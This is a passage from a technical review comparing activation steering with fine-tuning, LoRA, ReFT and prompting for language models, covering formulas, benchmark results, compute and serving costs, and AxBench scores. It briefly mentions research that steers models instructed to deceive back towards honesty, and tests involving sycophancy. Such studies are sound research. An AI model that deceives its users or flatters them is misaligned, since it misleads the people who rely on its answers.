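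- Doing both gives k(x + cF(x)), and k = −1 with c = −2 is correct everywhere.

Fine-tuning can't change the part of the residual stream that bypasses the layer, and steering can't separate that part from the layer's output. In a real model the two parts rarely point in exactly the same direction, so either method can do better than it does here, sometimes by using very large values.

### Interventions learned by gradient descent

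The oracle varies from token to token, so an edit that imitates it has to compute its push from the activation. Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, learns such an edit by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Its best-known version, LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R has r rows of length 1 at right angles to each other, so Rh reads off r coordinates of the activation. The learned W and b compute new values for those coordinates, and the edit puts them in place of the old ones. When r = 1, writing u for the single row of R and w for the single row of W, this becomes

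h + bu + ((w − u)·h)u

which is a fixed vector plus a push whose strength is linear in the activation. LoReFT thus combines the two edits above. If w is zero, it simply sets the coordinate along u to b, much as clamping sets a feature.

Adila and colleagues use a looser version, h + W₂φ(W₁h), at every layer and at the post-block location. W₁ reduces the activation to r numbers and W₂ expands them again. With φ left out, the edit is (I + W₂W₁)h, the rank-r form of the earlier formula. They compared it with full fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT on six benchmarks of reading, common sense, science, mathematics and nested list operations. They also tried training just one fixed vector per layer, which by the earlier derivation is the same as training a bias. The average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, were:

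| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block, rank 8 | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

Post-block steering and ReFT each trained 0.04% as many parameters as the model contains, and the single vectors trained 0.003%. LoRA trained about ten times as many as post-block steering or ReFT. According to the abstract, the method consistently outperforms LoRA, but LoRA was 1.7 points ahead on Qwen.

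In the last column, trained biases came within five points of full fine-tuning on average, so adding the same vector whatever the input accounts for much of what fine-tuning achieved on these tasks. The gap was larger for Qwen on ListOps, where a model works out the result of nested list operations. There, a fixed vector per layer fell 11.8 points short of full fine-tuning and a rank-1 edit fell 13.5 short, but the rank-8 edit fell only 3.1 short. ListOps apparently needs several separate changes to the activations that depend on the input.

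The method also worked with other kinds of training. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 11.3% with post-block steering, 11.5% with full fine-tuning and 10.5% with LoRA. The standard errors were about half a point, so these differences could easily be noise. After reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 84.7% of problems with steering and 81.5% with LoRA. Its score before training was 10.2%, low enough to suggest that part of the gain came from finishing answers or formatting them correctly.

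Training weights and activations together seems to bring little practical benefit, although the absolute-value example suggests it should help. At first it hardly helped, because both sets of parameters learned nearly the same change. Adila and colleagues then restricted the steering edit to directions at right angles to the LoRA's. This combination was best or tied for best in five of nine comparisons, and its lead was never more than 0.6 points. With Llama on the common-sense test, it scored 59.3%, compared with 64.3% for a LoRA alone.

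These methods use the ordinary fine-tuning objective, which raises the probability of a desired answer. A preference objective compares two answers instead. Write P₊ for an answer's probability when the program adds v and P₋ for its probability when the program subtracts it. In outline, training raises

[log P₊(good) − log P₊(bad)] + [log P₋(bad) − log P₋(good)]

so that v favours the good answer and −v the bad one. Cao and colleagues trained vectors in both directions like this in 2024, and Wu and colleagues' RePS followed in 2025. The product is still a single vector with as many numbers as an activation, and an operator applies it exactly like a difference in means.

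### The form of an edit and the way it is fitted

In *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, a companion to the note on four tasks, Hewitt separates two choices that these methods tend to combine. The *form* is the shape of the intervention, such as a fixed vector or a rank-8 edit. The *estimator* is the procedure that sets its values, such as averaging, a preference objective or reinforcement learning. If averaged vectors do worse than LoRA, a fixed vector may be too simple, or averaging may just be a poor way to find one. The second explanation fits Hewitt's view that trained vectors generally steer better than averaged ones.

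A fine-tuned model can itself serve as the estimator. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start with a LoRA and multiply it by a strength s, so that s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. They then measure how fast the activation h at a chosen layer changes as s starts to rise:

v = average over prompts of the slope ∂h/∂s at s = 0

The steered activation, h + sv, has two sources of error. If the activation follows a curve as s increases, a straight line drifts away from it, and the bound on that error grows with s². The slope may also differ between prompts. If it is (2, 0) for one prompt and (0, 2) for another, the average is (1, 1), which is wrong for both. If the slopes are (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), the same average is nearly right for both.

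Kunda and colleagues show that the same second derivatives limit both errors, so a LoRA with smaller second derivatives converts to a better vector. Their method for combining several LoRAs keeps these derivatives small. They report that the resulting vectors control single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods. Converting LoRAs to vectors is mainly attractive for combining behaviours, because weight updates from separate fine-tuning runs can often be added successfully, whereas adding ordinary steering vectors often gives poor results.

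A prompt can also supply the target. Running a model with and without an instruction gives two activations for each later token, and their difference is the shift that would reproduce the instruction's effect at that token. One fixed vector can match these shifts only on average, but Heyman and Vandeputte's 2026 method imitates them token by token. Kunda and colleagues count this method among those that depart from h + αv and therefore lack a simple way to combine two behaviours.

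*Steer2Edit* goes in the other direction, converting existing steering vectors into rank-one weight edits spread across a model's components. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies the idea of a contrast to weights. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite, subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, and adds the result to the original model. In tests that included sycophancy, this often generalised further beyond the training examples than activation steering did before general abilities suffered. That would be surprising if the two methods were interchangeable. But they differ in both the form of the change and how it is estimated, so we can't tell from this result alone which difference is responsible.

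### GPT-6 Astra's weight edit

The rank-one equivalence was central to a recent dispute about Astra's work on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model prone to looping. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had Astra edit the model's weights directly, without gradients. Astra changed 131,072 of the model's 873 million weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They called this "weight-space programming" and predicted that language models will soon optimise neural networks by reasoning about their weights.

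Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works through what Astra did. Before the edit, 93% of the model's answers ran into the token limit. Astra computed its looping direction from just four pairs of texts and scaled it to length 1, which gives u. Astra then edited the matrix that ends the feed-forward step in layers 15 and 19. Column j of that matrix is wⱼ, the fixed vector that neuron j adds to the residual stream. For 64 neurons in each layer, Astra replaced it with

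wⱼ − 6(u·wⱼ)u

A neuron that used to push the stream by 1 along u now pushes it by −5. Each column changes by a multiple of the same vector, so the change to the matrix has rank one. If a is the list of neuron activities, the edited layer adds its usual output plus

(p·a)u

where pⱼ is −6(u·wⱼ) for the edited neurons and zero for the others. This is a push along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. ZhiW and three co-authors at the University of California, San Diego, make the same identification. They call Astra's edit a special case of context-dependent steering, and found that replacing p with a trained "sensing vector" improved the result further.

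"Weight edit" and "steering" describe the same computation here, and the disagreement is about how Astra found the edit. Astra got the direction from a difference in means, the most familiar method in steering research, and worked out the rest mostly by trial and error. Removing the looping direction from every neuron in the two layers raised accuracy on training problems from about 9% to 33%, and reversing it at three times that strength raised accuracy to 48%. The final version scored 55%, while a random direction scored 12.5%.

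Barry replaced about eight hours of trial and error with a standard optimisation problem. The solver looks for the smallest p that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and leaves productive tokens nearly unchanged. With Astra's direction, the resulting edit needed only eight neurons per layer and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. With a direction from the model's own traces, labelled by a simple repetition detector, it scored 47.8%. The edit had the same form each time, and the solver used much less compute to find values that worked about as well.

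### A bias in a model that has none

Ordinary gradient training fixed the same fault in a different way. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) measured which of Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights had the largest gradients when the model learned from its own correct answers, and trained only those. Changing 1,398 weights raised accuracy from 15.4% to about 43% with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 16.3%.

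Almost two-thirds of the chosen weights were in just four columns in the first three layers. A column is multiplied by one number in the layer's input, and these four numbers hardly varied. One of them averaged −2.688 with a standard deviation of only 0.067. Changing its column by Δ therefore adds roughly −2.7Δ to the residual stream at every token, whatever the text says. In general, if μ_c is the average of number c and Δ_c is the change to its column, the edit adds approximately

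b = sum over c of μ_cΔ_c

Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms in its linear layers, and gradient descent had in effect added them. To check this, Syed trained only the four columns, calculated the fixed vector b for each of the three layers, and added these vectors to the original model. On 96 problems, the steered model scored 45.8%, the model with edited weights 42.7% and the original 11.5%. The steered model finished fewer answers than the model with edited weights, 57 compared with 69, so the vectors reproduce the accuracy of the edit but not all of its effects. The test did not cover the remaining third of the 1,398 weights, which by themselves raised accuracy to about 33%.

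The same fault in the same model has two repairs, which correspond closely to the two exact cases. Syed's four-column edit is almost a constant push in the early layers. Astra's is an input-dependent push in the later layers, where its 64 neurons write 40–56% more along u on looping text than on text that finishes. Which repair scored higher depended on the number of tokens per answer. With 4,096 tokens, Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% under Astra's sampling settings and Astra's scored 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's 45.7%. Adding a larger version of Syed's edit at half strength to Astra's brought the score to 62.2% and halved the average answer length.

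Neither repair seems to have taught the model much mathematics. The original model already scored 41.0% with its thinking mode turned off, which avoids most of the looping. Astra could not meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops.

### Reinforcement learning as a constant push

If a fixed push to a model's activations mainly brings out abilities the model already has, it should reproduce the effects of training that also does this, and do worse when training adds something new. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that generate images and video. A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step it predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the picture. Developers often improve such models with reinforcement learning, using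 a score for qualities such as how accurately the output spells requested words or how well it matches human taste.

Meral and colleagues took eight publicly available models that had gone through reinforcement learning. They returned to each original model, froze it, and added fixed vectors to the output of every layer. The vectors differ between layers and between stages of sampling, but not between prompts. For one image generator they contain 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA that reinforcement learning had trained. Gradient descent chose them to minimise

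‖velocity of steered model − velocity of trained model‖²

and never saw the reward. On six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the improvement in reward. On two video models they recovered 89.8% and 111.9%. The figure above 100% is possible because the vectors imitate the trained model's predictions and not its score, so their errors can raise the reward as well as lower it.

The experiment also separates form from estimator better than most work on language models. For the spelling reward, the researchers filled the same set of vectors with numbers in three ways:

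| How they found the vectors | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Average difference between the two models' activations | 21.5% |
| Matching the trained model's velocity | 94.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the vectors alone | 104.6% |

A constant vector added to a model's activations can teach it to spell, but averaging did not find such a vector. Averaging did better on human taste, at 61.0%, mostly because it found nearly the right direction, though it made the vectors too short.

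It may seem odd that one set of vectors can make a generator write "OPEN" for one prompt and "BAKERY" for another. The vectors contain neither word, so the model must get the spelling from the prompt. Attention shows how a shared push can have different effects. Suppose a token in the image gives a share m of its attention to the prompt and the rest to other parts of the image. If steering adds the same vector δ to all the keys, the vectors that attention uses to score the prompt's tokens, the odds m/(1 − m) are multiplied by

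exp(q·δ/√d)

where q is the image token's own query vector and d is its length in numbers. A token with m = 0.2 has odds of 0.25. If the factor is 4, the odds become 1 and m rises to 0.5. For another token whose query is at right angles to δ, the factor is 1 and nothing changes.

The researchers confirmed that this route matters by having the image tokens read the unsteered model's representation of the prompt. Only 20.5% of the steered model's improvement in spelling survived, and only 26.4% of the improvement in the model trained with reinforcement learning. Steering and reinforcement learning therefore seem to work through the same mechanism, as well as reaching similar scores.

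Supervised fine-tuning was harder to reproduce with fixed vectors than reinforcement learning was. In a fairly extreme case of teaching something new, a generator was trained to draw a fictional person it had never seen. Fixed vectors still recovered 68–83% of the improvement in likeness, though a LoRA with equally few parameters recovered more. For the reinforcement-learning models, a LoRA of that size showed no detectable advantage over fixed vectors.

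There is less evidence for language models, but it supports the same conclusion. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and came close to the performance of full fine-tuning. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute. They leave open whether earning the rewards used in training never requires new input-dependent computation, or whether current training methods fail to learn it.

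## What does each approach cost to build and to run?

Changing a model's behaviour takes resources at four stages: collecting examples, computing the intervention, generating each token, and storing the result or switching to another behaviour. Compared with fine-tuning, steering mainly saves resources in storage, switching and, for averaged vectors, training. It saves almost nothing per token, and the search for a good layer and strength can take far more compute than calculating the vector.

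### The arithmetic for an 8-billion-parameter model

To process one token, Llama-3-8B performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 16 billion operations. Its activations have 4,096 numbers each, so adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 more additions, assuming the program has already multiplied v by α. That is about one extra operation for every four million the model already performs.

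The size of a LoRA depends on its rank and on which matrices it changes. A common choice is rank 8 on the matrices that compute attention's queries and values. In Llama-3-8B these measure 4,096 by 4,096 and 4,096 by 1,024. A LoRA stores r(d + k) numbers for each matrix, so each layer needs

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 106,496

and the 32 layers together need about 3.4 million. If the LoRA stays separate from the weights, each of these numbers costs one multiplication and one addition per token. If an engineer merges it into the weights, it costs nothing extra.

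Processing a 60-token instruction takes one pass, or 960 billion operations, before the model writes anything. A server can cache the keys and values that attention computes for those tokens and reuse them for every request that starts with the same instruction. Each new token must still attend to the instruction's 60 tokens, which adds about 31 million operations.

| Approach | Numbers stored | Extra operations per generated token | Share of 16 billion |
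|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| Steering vectors, all 32 layers | 131,072 | 131,072 | 0.0008% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 3.4 million | 6.8 million | 0.04% |
| LoRA, merged | 3.4 million | 0 | 0 |
| 60-token instruction, cached | 3.9 million | 31 million | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | 0 | 0 |

Steering therefore uses at least as much compute per token as a merged LoRA, and it uses the same amount only if an engineer builds a fixed steering vector into a bias term. It uses only 0.2% less compute than the cached instruction.

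The differences in storage are much larger. At two bytes per number, 1,000 steering vectors take up 8 megabytes, 1,000 LoRAs 6.8 gigabytes, and 1,000 fully fine-tuned models 16 terabytes.

### Wu's critique of efficiency claims

Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, objected to researchers calling rank-one steering efficient in a "hand-wavy way". In this blog post from July 2025, Wu asks them to count memory and computation, and to start with a prompt as the baseline. For an instruction of x tokens, the cached keys and values take up

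x × (d_k + d_v) × L

numbers, where d_k and d_v are the sizes of a key and a value in one layer and L is the number of layers. The instruction's share of the cache is therefore x divided by the total number of tokens. A 100-token instruction takes up about 2.4% of a 4,096-token cache, while by Wu's count a steering vector is about 0.02% as large as that cache. The vector is a hundred times smaller, but the instruction is already a small part of what the server has to hold.

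Wu's main point is right, but several of the figures are wrong. For a 50-token instruction in a 16,384-token context, the computing overhead is 0.0001% in the post's text, 0.008% in its table and about 0.014% by its formula. Wu also assumes keys and values of 64 numbers per layer, while Llama-3-8B stores 1,024 for each, and leaves the feed-forward weights out of the model's baseline computation. With Llama-3-8B's real dimensions, a 400-token instruction adds a little over 1% to the computation for each token in a 4,096-token context, compared with the figure of below 0.06% in Wu's conclusion. That is still so small that computation alone is rarely a reason to replace an instruction with a vector.

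### Examples and training

Steering doesn't necessarily need less data than fine-tuning. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, and put the cost at about $0.008 per concept. A language model wrote the positive examples. The fine-tuning baselines, including LoRA, trained on the positive half of the same set. (How well each method works with so few examples is a separate question.)

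Averaging saves computation because it needs no gradients. Suppose each of the 144 examples has 200 tokens. A difference in means requires one pass over 28,800 tokens, or about 460 trillion operations. Training a LoRA also requires a backward pass, which takes about as many operations again, and usually several rounds over the data. Three rounds on all the examples would take about 2,800 trillion operations. A GPU running at 400 trillion operations per second would finish the average in about one second and the LoRA in about seven, so the saving hardly matters for a data set this small. Averaging has a larger advantage with hundreds of thousands of examples, or for developers who don't have a GPU with enough memory for training. Full fine-tuning with Adam, a standard optimiser, typically needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for this model, compared with 16 gigabytes to run it.

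Vectors trained by gradient descent save less. Adila and Cooper note in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that ReFT can match LoRA with 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters. This reduces storage and optimiser memory, but every training example still requires a forward pass through the model and a backward pass to the edited layer. Ostermann and colleagues similarly rate difference-based steering as efficient in both data and computation, steering with trained vectors as mixed, and dictionary methods such as SAEs as resource-intensive.

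### Searching and judging

A vector is useful only at a suitable layer and strength, and finding them takes many trials. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) searched 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 combinations for each behaviour and model. For open-ended writing, they built each vector from 128 pairs of answers and set aside 32 prompts for validation. A full search on those prompts requires 3,520 new answers, almost 14 times as many as went into the vector, and a person or an LLM judge has to grade them all.

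Hundia and colleagues reduce the search with a measure called the discriminability index, d′, which compares the gap between the two groups of examples along v with the spread inside each group:

d′ = |average of positives − average of negatives| / √(average of the two variances)

In the politeness example, the dot products with v = (3, −1) are 8 and 14 for the polite texts, and 2 and 0 for the rude ones. The averages are 11 and 1, and the variances are 9 and 1, so d′ is 10/√5, or about 4.5. The calculation reuses the activations that produced the vector, so it needs no further runs of the model.

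Testing only the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs instead of 110. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered a median of 83% of the improvement that the full search found. Testing the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15 runs and recovered 97%, or 90–100% in open-ended writing. The shortcut sometimes misses a good layer. For hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B, testing one layer raised the score from 0.36 to 0.48 and testing three raised it to 0.66, while the full search reached 0.80.

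In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) allowed 50 trials per concept as standard for this search, which takes almost four hours with the Gemma models unless earlier runs have already covered some of the settings. Each trial tested one layer and strength by producing 100 answers, which took about four minutes to generate and another 30 seconds to judge. To shorten the search, they ranked layers by how well the differences between paired examples agree in direction at the last token of the prompt. Searching only the 15 best-ranked layers cut the trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average. All their experiments, including exploratory ones, used an estimated 4,000 GPU-hours.

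Tuning the strength alone can also take a lot of compute. AxBench fixes the layer but tries 14 strengths on 10 instructions for each concept, so the judge has 140 answers to grade. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trains a predictor to identify, from the first few tokens generated at each strength, which answers are promising enough to finish. This roughly halves the compute needed for the search. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) learns the strength during training instead. This adds as many as 768 training runs to the initial tuning but avoids a search over 14 strengths for every new vector. It can therefore save compute overall for someone who plans to make hundreds of vectors, but not for someone who needs two or three.

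Fine-tuning also has settings to search, such as the learning rate, the rank and the number of rounds, and each combination needs its own training run. Prompts need drafting and testing. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, point out that AxBench's prompting baseline relies on a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write an instruction for each concept, which is work that speed measurements don't include. But developers who change models can often reuse an instruction, while they have to rebuild a vector or a LoRA. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found that the best layers were 29–40% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B but about halfway through Qwen3.6-27B, and concluded that each new model needs its own search.

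### Training a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take much more work to set up. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes training SAEs with 131,072 features on 500 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Each feature has 4,096 weights in the encoder and another 4,096 in the decoder, so an SAE for one layer has about 1.07 billion weights, more than an eighth as many as the model itself. Computing the activations at layer 8 and training the SAE on them takes roughly 5 quintillion operations, about 10,000 times as many as the difference in means above. At the same GPU speed, this takes between three and four hours. Someone then has to label the features and test which ones steer the model.

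Training an SAE makes sense if many people share it, as researchers do with Gemma Scope, the public collection that AxBench used. A developer who wants only one behaviour, and already has examples of it, would also be training 131,071 directions they don't need.

### Measured speed

Measurements of fixed vectors mostly agree with the arithmetic. Herbster and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B on one request at a time and measured 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering and 60.62 with a fixed vector. Two methods that adjust the steering for each token took 60.84 and 61.29 milliseconds. These differences are noise, since the unsteered model was slower than two of the three steered versions. Jin and colleagues also found no slowdown on Gemma-2-9B, measuring 57.0 milliseconds with a difference-in-means vector and 57.2 without steering.

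However, both experiments processed one request at a time, while commercial servers process many together using software built for speed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the same 256 mathematics problems in three setups. Hugging Face's standard library produced 24.1 tokens per second handling one problem at a time and 653.5 with batches of 32, and the serving engine vLLM produced 13,392.5. A delay too small to notice in the slowest setup could be a substantial part of the running time in the fastest.

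Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, built steering into vLLM and measured it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used vectors made entirely of zeros, so that the answers stayed the same length and only the work of adding the vectors could affect the speed. In tokens per second, the results were:

| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | Batched, up to 128 tokens | Batched, up to 2,048 tokens |
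|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors at all layers | 44.4 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

Xu and colleagues call the overhead of steering minimal, which is reasonable for long batched answers, where steering all layers reduced throughput by 6.5%, but three vectors slowed a single short request by 34%. The extra arithmetic can't explain that slowdown, since one vector at every layer adds about 43,000 operations to some 3 billion. Most of the delay must come from the software that interrupts each layer to apply the vector. A larger model spends longer on each layer, so the same interruption should slow it proportionally less. The choice of software affects speed far more than the number of vectors does. When steering all layers on long batched answers, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as the library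 pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng.

Steering can also prevent a server from using its normal optimisations, such as CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine replays without preparing each one again. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) kept CUDA graphs on for LoRA and full fine-tuning but had to turn them off for training runs with steering vectors, because the steering code changes activations in the middle of vLLM's computation. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) also added steering to vLLM, which cut experiments from the several hours they took with research libraries to tens of minutes. But vLLM left out the steering whenever it recomputed part of its cache, so a developer who missed this could get answers that were only partly steered.

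Switching between behaviours is easier with vectors than with merged LoRAs. A server can process requests for different behaviours in one batch by adding a different vector to each. A merged LoRA gives every request the same behaviour, so the operator needs either another copy of the model or unmerged LoRAs and software that can apply different ones in the same batch. If a vector also changes the activations at the prompt's tokens, the cached keys and values in later layers depend on that vector. Requests with different vectors then can't share them, even if they start with the same long instruction. Steering only the answer avoids this, but Herbster and colleagues found that it restored honesty much less effectively in models that had been told to deceive.

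### Extra passes and longer answers

More elaborate methods give up some or all of the speed of a fixed vector. JAM writes a draft before it steers, which made its answers take 84% longer. *SteerVLM* (2025), a method for models that take both images and text, runs the model an extra time without steering to compare the activations. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) first tries steering 32 layers at a given token. If it rejects the result, it tries 16, then 8, and so on. It also does a preliminary calculation, which delays the first token.

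SAE steering can add almost no running time or slow a model noticeably, depending on how the program applies it. Jin and colleagues measured no clear slowdown, as we would expect when a program only adds a feature's stored direction. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) ran activations through the SAE's encoder and decoder at every step, in language models that refine a whole text repeatedly instead of writing it token by token. Generation took 5–51% longer than without steering, compared with at most 3% longer for contrastive vectors. To clamp a feature, a program often needs to compute only that feature. But some SAEs keep only the k most active features, and AxBench notes that finding them requires running the whole encoder.

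Methods that compute gradients while the model generates text can be slower still. If the gradient passes through only a small classifier, as in K-Steering, this may add little computation. If it passes back through the model's layers, it takes about as much computation as another forward pass through those layers, and some methods repeat this several times per token.

Steering can also change how much computation an answer takes by changing its length. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) steers a model only at uncertain points in its reasoning, using about 50 vectors totalling less than 300 kilobytes. On Qwen3-4B, this slowed generation by 1.8% but shortened answers by 3.1%, so the average request took 15.27 seconds instead of 15.48. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion with a fixed vector, high steering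 strengths increased the average answer from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, nearly tripling the computation needed to generate it.

### One network that produces many vectors

Training a separate vector for each of hundreds of behaviours takes a lot of compute. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) instead train a hypernetwork, a network that generates parameters for another model. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and produces a steering vector.

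The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model it will steer, without the last few layers. In the best version, each of its layers also attends to the original model's activations on the user's request. A small network converts the final activation into a vector, and the program adds this vector to the original model's residual stream. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to make the steered model more likely to write the example answers, while the original model's weights stay fixed. After that, the hypernetwork can produce vectors for new descriptions without further examples or training.

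Sun and colleagues compare its cost with that of ReFT-r1, AxBench's strongest steering method, which takes about 666 trillion operations to train one vector for the small model Gemma-2-2B. They trained HyperSteer on different numbers of concepts until it reached the same error on ten test concepts. The cost per concept, in trillions of operations, closely followed the curve

f(c) = 87.7 + 1,521 × e^(−0.0034c)

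where c is the number of concepts. With 10 concepts, HyperSteer costs about 1,560 per concept, more than twice as much as separate vectors. The curve falls below 666 at about 284 concepts. At 1,000 concepts the cost is about 139, or roughly a fifth of ReFT-r1's. A developer with a dozen behaviours should therefore train separate vectors, while a service that lets users describe any style they like could benefit from HyperSteer. The comparison covers only ReFT-r1. A difference in means is cheaper to compute, so against that method HyperSteer would need more concepts to break even, if it ever did.

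HyperSteer also adds work at run time, because its best version reads each request before producing a vector. On Gemma-2-2B, Jin and colleagues found that processing the prompt took 124 milliseconds with HyperSteer and 35 without steering. The speed per token after that was almost unchanged, so a 128-token answer takes only about 4% longer. Memory is the larger burden, because the hypernetwork has 2.6 billion parameters, about as many as the model it steers.

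Jin and colleagues' own method, FLAS, also works from a description, but it uses a single added transformer block with 98 million trained parameters and recalculates the push at every token, in three steps. It processes the prompt in 55 milliseconds but takes 51.8 milliseconds per token instead of 34.1, so the same 128-token answer takes about 52% longer. Jin and colleagues expect better-optimised code to reduce the slowdown per token to 25–30% on this model.

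## Does steering control what a model writes better than fine-tuning or prompting?

Steering saves little computation per token, so the case for it depends largely on how reliably it produces the intended behaviour while keeping answers fluent and relevant. In the broadest comparison so far, no steering method brought out a concept more strongly than a well-written instruction without causing more side effects. But some steering methods push a behaviour further than that instruction does, and one has outperformed LoRA when both had only ten example answers to learn from.

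### AxBench

Before Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025, most tests of steering compared a few methods on small tasks. AxBench compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts. The goal is always to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated requests.

Wu and colleagues tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned models from Google with 26 and 42 layers. For each layer they drew 500 concepts from labels that language models had written for SAE features. Every concept therefore has a feature whose label matches it, which should have helped the SAEs.

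GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 positive examples for each concept, while the 72 negative examples are Gemma's unsteered answers to other instructions. A difference in means computed from these examples therefore captures differences between the two models' writing as well as the concept. The prompting baseline uses only a written instruction, without these examples.

The requests come from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and the answers are at most 128 tokens long. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength that did best on five requests and scored it on five others.

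Each answer's total is the harmonic mean of the judge's three grades, for the concept, the instruction and fluency. Two of Jørgensen and Hansen's steered answers show how this works. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the others:

3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5

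With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing the sights of Beijing. It scored 1 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 0 for following the instruction. The ordinary average is 1, but the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Putting 0.01 in place of the zero shows where the total is heading:

3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/0.01) = 0.03

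Smaller values bring it still closer to zero, however good the other two scores are, so researchers set the total to 0.

Since the three scores are whole numbers, the only possible totals are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. An average of 0.24 therefore means that at least 76% of the answers got a zero for something. The average totals were:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
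|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.68 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

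(Prompting has no layer of its own. Its scores differ between columns because each layer has its own list of concepts.)

Prompting's lead comes entirely from its results on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B it was level with LoReFT, the trained low-rank edit to activations, and only a little ahead of full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues had the resources to test on only 20 concepts. On Gemma-2-9B prompting's score rose by about half, while LoRA's fell slightly. A larger model apparently makes better use of an instruction but doesn't necessarily learn more from 72 examples.

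ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, came closest to fine-tuning among the single-vector methods. It trains one vector w to both detect a concept and steer towards it. During training, each token gets a detection score of max(0, h·w), and the program adds w to every activation at a strength equal to the average of the k highest scores in the text. Gradient descent then raises the probability of the example answers and lowers the detection scores outside the top k. After training, an operator adds w at a fixed strength, as with any steering vector. At the earlier of the two layers in each model, ReFT-r1 scored about as well as LoRA.

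### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

AxBench also measures how well each method detects concepts, using the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Linear probes scored 0.940, almost the same as difference in means (0.942) and ReFT-r1 (0.938). But the probes scored less than half as high as difference in means at steering, and less than a fifth as high as ReFT-r1. This is large-scale evidence for the earlier point that a direction can detect a property without controlling it.

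The SAEs give a similar result. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best detected each concept in the training examples, instead of relying on the existing labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

### A second chance for sparse autoencoders

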